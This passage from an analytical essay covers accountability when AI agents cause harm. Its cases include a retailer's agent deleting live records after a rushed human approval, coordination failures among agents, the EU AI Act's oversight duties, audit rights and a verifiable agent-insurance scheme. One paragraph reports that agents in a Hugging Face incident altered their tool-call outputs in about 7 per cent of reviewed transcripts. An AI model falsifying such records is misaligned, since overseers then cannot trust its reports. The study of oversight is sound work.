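All four helped to cause the loss. The employee's part is the most visible, but another employee would probably have approved the script too. If she was as tired as Anthropic's testers were after 50 prompts, about 95 of 100 employees in her position would have approved it, though that test is only a rough guide here. If the administrator had given the agent a copy of the database instead of the live one, the script could not have deleted any live records, whoever answered the prompts.

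She bears some blame if she knew that she had stopped reading. She could have told someone or left the remaining prompts for the morning, provided her managers would have accepted the delay. The administrator is more to blame because the administrator had the log, the means to change the rule and more time to think. That judgement would change if the administrator had asked for a separate copy of the database and a manager had refused to pay for it. The vendor is hardly to blame if it published its miss rate and advised against relying on the reviewer for live data, but it is to blame if its salespeople promised the company that the reviewer caught every dangerous deletion.

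The verdict on the employee would also change if the prompt had stated that the script would delete 4,000 customers, including 300 with open refunds. She would then have had the information and the power to refuse, and approving the script would have been a serious lapse even late in the day.

Legally, the customers would normally claim against the retailer, which owes them their refunds whoever was at fault. The retailer might then claim against the vendor, but their contract might limit what it can recover. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms of mid-2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, if the retailer paid the vendor $20,000 a year and lost $400,000, it could recover at most 5 per cent of the loss.

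The duty to explain falls mainly on the people who can explain the most. The employee can describe one click, but only the administrator can explain why the agent had access to live data, and only the vendor can explain why its reviewer allowed the script. If the company ends its inquiry once it has identified the employee, it will have found a cause but learned almost nothing that could help it prevent another loss.

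### Do agents need new management structures?

MIT Sloan Management Review asked a panel of experts whether agents call for new approaches to management and accountability, and 25 per cent resisted the idea. The percentage reflects only the opinions of people an editor invited, so it matters less than the experts' disagreement.

One argument for new structures is that managers cannot supervise agents the way they supervise people. A manager can talk to people, review a sample of their work and rely on them to object to a foolish instruction, but agents are too fast and too numerous for that. According to an MIT Sloan article on companies that delegate work to agents, too much supervision cancels the benefit of autonomy, and too little exposes the company to risk. Older methods of accountability also work poorly when many people and systems contribute to a decision. MIT Sloan Management Review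 Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* gives the example of Boeing, which dismissed its chief executive after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The underlying quality problems persisted, and in 2024 a door plug blew off another 737 MAX in flight.

Sceptics can use the same example to argue that companies had trouble with accountability before AI agents, since Boeing's failures didn't involve any. A company is answerable for the tools it chooses, and managers have long had to define jobs, limit access and check results. Talk of holding an agent accountable can even do harm, because people may come to think that something other than a person could answer for the damage. The retailer needed somebody to notice that one employee was answering 60 prompts a day and that the agent could delete live data, which required no new theory of management.

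The argument from coordination is harder for the sceptics to answer. Suppose a company keeps three copies of its archive and three agents are looking for ways to save storage. Each one asks a different employee for permission to delete a copy:

```
Agent A asks to delete copy 1.   Its approver sees copies 2 and 3.
Agent B asks to delete copy 2.   Its approver sees copies 1 and 3.
Agent C asks to delete copy 3.   Its approver sees copies 1 and 2.
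```

If the three employees check at the same time, each will correctly find two other copies and approve the deletion. The archive is then gone, although every agent had a competent and attentive supervisor. Passi and Singh describe related failures in which one agent does not request information it needs or passes on only part of it. They conclude that supervision has to cover the whole workflow. In the Hugging Face attack, agents also coordinated without anybody planning it.

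Somebody therefore has to watch the combined effect of all the agents and have the authority to halt them together. Elish draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used Three Mile Island to argue in 1984 that tightly connected systems fail through the interaction of their parts. Nuclear plants and airlines have had people responsible for whole systems for decades, but most firms that run office software have not, so the job would be new to them. The sceptics are right about who should answer for an agent, but their case is weaker if they assume that existing job descriptions cover this supervision.

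### What the rules require

A law can require a supervisor who is able to notice and prevent harm, or it can require only that a supervisor be present. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of the current rules on this point. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some products.

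Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable supervisors to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

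Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use, and it must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

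Together the articles require an effective supervisor, so nominal supervision should not comply. Faas and colleagues likewise argue that supervision based on a "pseudo-choice" should not satisfy the Act. But neither article contains a measure of effectiveness, such as a minimum share of planted errors that supervisors must catch. A provider could claim to have dealt with automation bias by describing it in a training module, although Parasuraman and Manzey found that training does not prevent the bias.

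The Act would probably not have helped the retailer's customers, since removing duplicate records is not one of the high-risk uses. If the same agent ranked job applicants, both articles would apply, but not until December 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to that date for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

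Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit an agent's access in advance, divide responsibilities clearly among the parties involved, and choose the points at which a person must approve an action, such as before an irreversible step. It also warns that automation bias can weaken these approvals and recommends checking that they remain effective. This is the standard of an effective supervisor, and it would cover the retailer's case. But the framework is voluntary, although a company that ignores it may still be liable under other laws for what its agent does.

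Illinois has taken a different approach with its audit law. Auditors examine a company's practices rather than approve its agents' actions, so an audit requirement does not by itself give an agent a supervisor. It could still improve supervision if auditors tested how well the company's reviewers perform, rather than only confirming that a review step exists.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These company-level measures do not require a person to supervise any particular agent. Because the accord is voluntary, an employee or customer could not rely on it in court.

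### Owners with the power to stop an agent

Naming an owner for each agent gives one person a reason to learn what it does, but it can also set that person up as a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for harm they had little control over. The Uber safety driver was a named person who could brake, but having her in that role did not correct the software or turn the car's own braking system back on.

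Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign supervision only if they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise it needs. A company can check whether an agent's owner has enough authority by asking what would happen if the owner stopped the agent on a busy afternoon and turned out to be wrong. If the owner would need a manager's permission, or would be penalised for the delay, they don't have real authority to stop it. The owner of the retailer's agent would also need to control its access and the number of prompts, because the employee could already stop the script and that was not enough.

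### Audit rights and incident reporting

A right to audit gives a customer or an independent reviewer access to the records of an incident. Passi and Singh want deployers to require this right, along with clear procedures for reporting failures. Without it, the retailer might have to rely on its vendor to hand over evidence of the vendor's own fault. The agent's own account is not reliable enough to replace these records. Hua and colleagues cite METR's finding that agents in the Hugging Face incident altered what their tool calls returned in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR reviewed.

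Records therefore need protection from both the agent and the company that runs it. An audit right is most useful if the contract specifies what the vendor must log, how long it must keep the logs and how soon it must hand them over. Even a complete log may record only that the employee approved the script. An investigator would also need the text of the prompt, the reviewer's verdict and the number of prompts the employee had answered.

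Incident reporting serves people outside the contract. In the Medicare case, the Australian agency depended on OpenAI's report and waited weeks for it. A duty to report can shorten such delays if the deadline runs from the first credible sign of harm rather than from the end of the company's investigation, because the company controls when its investigation ends. Reports can also reveal patterns that no single company would notice, but they need to describe the rules and workload as well as the last person to approve the action, or a public register would only list human errors.

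### Insurance

Matthias mentions insurance, along with taxation, as a way society spreads the cost of accidents that are no one's fault. Insurance fits the responsibility gap he described better than blame does, but it doesn't explain a failure or restore lost data.

Hua and colleagues have built a version for agents. The agent's provider makes a promise that software can check, for example that an email agent will write only to people on a fixed list, and deposits money to back it. As the agent works, a recorder logs each tool call and computes a short code from the log, which would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. The user receives signed codes, and a public ledger stores some of them. A user who suspects a violation files a claim with a small deposit, which discourages baseless claims. The provider has three days to produce the log. An independent verifier checks it, and the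 user receives a fixed payment if the agent broke the promise or if the log is missing or altered.

On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8 per cent when the agents recorded permissions and other relevant facts in a structured form. It also wrongly found violations at a rate of 6.7 per cent, or 7.4 per cent with the better records. Such errors add up if violations are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain a violation, the second pair of rates applies to each run, and users file a claim for all of them:

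```
correct payments     20 × 79.8%  =  16
mistaken payments   980 × 7.4%   =  73
```

The provider would make more than four mistaken payments for every correct one. Real users would not dispute every run, but some would file unfounded disputes if the chance of an undeserved payment were high enough to justify the deposit.

A more basic difficulty is that an approval given without reading protects the provider as completely as a careful one. One promise the system supports is that the agent will take no destructive action without permission. At the 60th prompt, the retailer's employee gave permission for the exact script that then ran, so the verifier would find that the agent had kept its promise, and the retailer would receive nothing. A promise that the agent would never delete more than 100 records in a session would have paid out, because it does not depend on anyone's consent. A company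 buying such cover should prefer limits of this kind.

The payment might still bear little relation to the loss. Hua and colleagues criticise existing contracts for this, but their own system pays a fixed sum for each broken promise. In their example, the provider's reserve is ten times the payment, so the 11th successful claimant has to wait until the provider adds money. This is a risk when many customers use the same agent, because one fault could affect them all on the same day. An ordinary insurer would spread the risk over many providers. Here each provider puts up its own money, which keeps its incentive to prevent harm but makes the arrangement more like a security deposit than insurance. Only claimants registered before the session can collect, so the 300 customers waiting for refunds would still have to pursue the retailer.
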